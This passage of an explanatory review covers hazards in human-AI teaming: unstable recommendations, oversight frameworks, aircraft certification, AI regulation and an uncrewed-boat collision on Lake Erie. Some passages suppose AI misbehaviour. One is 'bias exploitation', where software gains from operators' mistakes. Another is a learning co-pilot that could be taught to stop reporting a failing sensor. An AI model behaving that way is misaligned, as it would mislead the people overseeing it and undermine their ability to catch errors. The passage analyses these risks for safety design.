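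The recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. Larwood and colleagues trace the causes and consequences of a recommendation that makes no sense. They find two possible causes, which are data at the edge of what the software can handle and an order that changes with every small change in its input. The controller then has to decide without usable advice, which removes the benefit of having the software. If this happens repeatedly, controllers may stop reading the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them.

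Even a small error can make the order unstable. Suppose putting the extra aircraft fourth in the queue would cause a total delay of 11.0 minutes, and putting it fifth would cause 11.2. If each new wind reading moves either estimate by up to 0.3 minutes, the recommendation can flip at every update. Hysteresis would prevent this, as it does in adaptive automation. The designer could keep the displayed order until a new one would save at least a minute, since the two estimates can't differ by more than 0.8 minutes. In a fuel emergency, the software would need to ignore that rule, because saving less than a minute might matter.

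Larwood and colleagues suggest other remedies, including a warning when conditions approach the design's limits, training that gives controllers a realistic degree of trust, and checks for unusual patterns in what operators accept. They concede that software may have difficulty detecting those limits. They have not tested whether analysts find more hazards with the method than with an older one, or whether two analysts using it would find the same hazards.

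### Which failures the method would find

The method is best at finding discoordination caused by a bad exchange, such as a message that comes too late or that the operator can't interpret. But none of the six questions directly covers whether the operator can understand the output in time, even though that is the failure in the example.

The method is weaker at finding exchanges that are missing from a design. The drone and its operator both search sector A because neither sends the other its destination. A diagram of the existing design has no arrow for that message, so the analyst has no prompt to consider it. The interdependence analysis in *Coactive Design* would help, because it starts from the information each teammate needs.

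An analyst is likely to find conflict only by comparing the human's goals with the machine's. The landing software is designed to limit delays across all flights, while a controller may want to land one aircraft however much it delays the others. The questions about use compare the operator's intentions with the designer's, so an analyst might record a controller's sensible refusal to use the software as disuse and recommend more training, when the real remedy could be to change what the software optimises.

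None of the questions covers bias exploitation, in which the machine gains when the operator judges badly. The question about bias covers only whether the machine's unacceptable outputs follow a pattern. A paired-loop diagram also shows a single decision, whereas exploitation usually develops over many decisions as the software learns from the results. To find it, the analyst would have to add an arrow from the record of accepted advice back to the software's training, and ask whether the software's score would rise if operators made more mistakes. Larwood and colleagues invite others to add questions, so this one would fit their method easily.

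### Overseeing the team

Hazard analysis during design needs to be followed by oversight once the system is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the task, which people may do with an AI system, from the oversight of that task. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risks, decide whether to intervene, and watch the effects of any intervention. The framework has three layers of oversight, which work at different speeds. In air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors correct individual outputs in real time, engineers look for trends over weeks or months, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules.

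This picture includes people who are not in Larwood and colleagues' two loops. If a controller is too busy to judge a recommendation, a supervisor can split the sector and give part of it to someone else. But the controller is both a user of the AI and its first overseer, so checking it takes time from the rest of the job. If each recommendation takes 30 seconds to check, checking 40 an hour would take 20 minutes, and checking 120 would take the whole hour.

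Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the ability and a practical opportunity to intervene. They warn that otherwise an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real power to do so. They filled in their template for four fields, and in hiring they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. They have not yet shown that organisations using the template have fewer accidents.

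Their air traffic case could also allow bias exploitation. Developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected, and retrain the models. Compliance staff would need to check that developers score recommendations by what happened to the traffic, not by whether controllers accepted them.

In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) focus on how one problem leads to another. They sort risks into six groups: misplaced trust, mental burden, unclear accountability, loss of skill, misaligned goals, and anxiety about AI. They place these along four stages, from dividing the work to using AI over the long term. For example, if managers leave roles vague and reduce people to clicking approval buttons, people lose track of events and then have to do extra, unrecognised work to repair the resulting breakdowns.

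A remedy can also start such a chain. A detailed explanation may overload a busy clinician, who then accepts the AI's answer to save effort. At the imaginary airport, training controllers to stop ignoring the software could lead them to accept orders they don't understand. Ahmed and colleagues offer their account as a conceptual model for others to test, so it is more useful for suggesting side effects to check than for predicting how often they occur.

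### Evidence for new kinds of pilot

Aircraft certification shows how hard it is to supply the evidence required for these analyses. Neogi and colleagues consider electric aircraft that take off vertically and could serve as air taxis. Computers turn the pilot's inputs into commands for the rotors, and one person might eventually supervise several aircraft. US rules for large airliners already require equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. But they are based on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool its pilots are responsible for using safely.

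That assumption also affects hazard assessments. For each equipment failure, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond, based on analysis from a separate human-factors team. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two industry committees to address this division of work, and a subcommittee has begun drafting guidance. Analysts can often rely on experience for familiar cockpits, but new roles have no such history, so developers will need simulator studies and other fresh evidence.

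Some designs may leave the pilot unable to help. Neogi and colleagues argue that an assessment should rely on a pilot's intervention only if the pilot has enough time, understands the situation and still has the necessary skill. Removing the pilot on those grounds alone would be unwise, because pilots also deal with failures nobody planned for. In one set of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, 55% involved equipment malfunctions, and more than 45% of those malfunctions had no checklist or set procedure, which is about a quarter of all the incidents (0.55 × 0.45).

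Designers also cannot assume that teammates will catch each other's failures. Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle's battery was weakening and would eventually hold too little energy for its trip. No monitoring arrangement caught the problem perfectly without false alarms. Monitoring also added work, and busy team members put it off until it was too late to be useful. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, so the researchers suggest making checks an explicit duty, as airline crews do.

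Another NASA-funded team, led by Collins Aerospace, built an automated co-pilot that learned when a pilot wanted alerts about unreliable sensors. The researchers used formal methods to prove that the system met its requirements, but a proof covers only the requirements and situations included in it. The co-pilot's reward came from the pilot's responses, which followed a script in training. A real pilot who found the alerts annoying could teach such a system not to report a failing sensor, unless one of the requirements prevented it.

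Since no analysis will find every hazard, Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing these aircraft in stages. The aircraft would first be used for work such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief, where the public benefit could justify an unknown risk. Data collected along the way might reveal problems before an accident.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This is a modest safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Dobbe relays a broader objection that human oversight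 can become a rubber stamp and leave frontline staff blamed for failures they could not control.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment gave providers of standalone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, but left the human-oversight duties unchanged. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the deadline is in August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal commentary, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mainly postponed them.

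Article 5, which already applies, comes closer to addressing bias exploitation. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a misleading display that software had learned to use by accident.

The AI Act excludes military systems and leaves much of aviation to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a person, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. It divides teaming into cooperation, in which the machine does a predefined share of the work and reports back, and collaboration, in which both sides share situation awareness and can reassign tasks as they go. Collaboration needs more evidence about communication and shared understanding. The guidance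 indicates what the agency expects applicants to show, though it is not itself law.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, required weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every attack. It also called for displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The wording allows for defences that must react within seconds, but "appropriate" is hard to test. The Patriot incidents of 2003 showed that a person's approval can add little protection, so a useful test would have to measure how often operators catch a wrong identification in the time they have.

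### The Lake Erie collision

All these rules concentrate on the people who use or oversee the machine. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) describes an accident involving a boater who did neither. On 10 August 2024, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using a 16-foot uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie, off Monroe, Michigan. The boat was holding its position automatically, returning to set points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. The boater's 45-foot recreational boat hit it at about 20 knots, throwing him to the deck. He had minor injuries, and the research boat was a total loss.

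The NTSB's investigation, which reported in October 2026, found that nobody was in a position to prevent the collision:

| | Chance of detecting the other vessel | Ability to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Research boat | Could not assess traffic | Could only return to its set points |
| Remote pilot, working from home | Navigation cameras were off | Could have steered it remotely, if aware of the danger |
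| Recreational boater | Poor, with a foot of hull showing in three-foot waves | Could have turned or slowed down |

The boater was not using radar, a chart plotter or the radio system that identifies nearby vessels, and the rules did not require him to. Radar probably would not have helped much, because the research boat's fibreglass hull reflects it poorly. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the research boat had no horn or other sound signal.

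The NTSB judged the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient for an area with regular boat traffic. At 20 knots a boat covers 1.7 nautical miles in five minutes, so a pilot who checked a working camera every five minutes could still miss its whole approach. NOAA's own system worked as designed, and the pilot and the research boat had the same goal, so a diagram of their two loops might have looked sound. The analyst would have needed to add a third loop for other boaters and ask whether they could see the machine and predict what it would do.

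Two days after the collision, NOAA (2024) recorded that the Coast Guard was asking how the vessel operated, what lights it had and how it avoided collisions. No industry-wide standard covered how visible such vessels must be or how they should avoid others in US inland and territorial waters. Ships must keep a proper lookout. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) cites a Coast Guard officer's study arguing that uncrewed vessels do not meet this duty.

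The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to set national standards and write them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to make its vessels easier to detect, test them against the traffic they will meet, and match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location. It also asked the manufacturer to make the design more visible. The NTSB can only recommend these changes. The Coast Guard began drafting guidance on uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and had begun drafting a policy on autonomous and remotely controlled vessels by July 2021. It had published neither when the NTSB issued its report.
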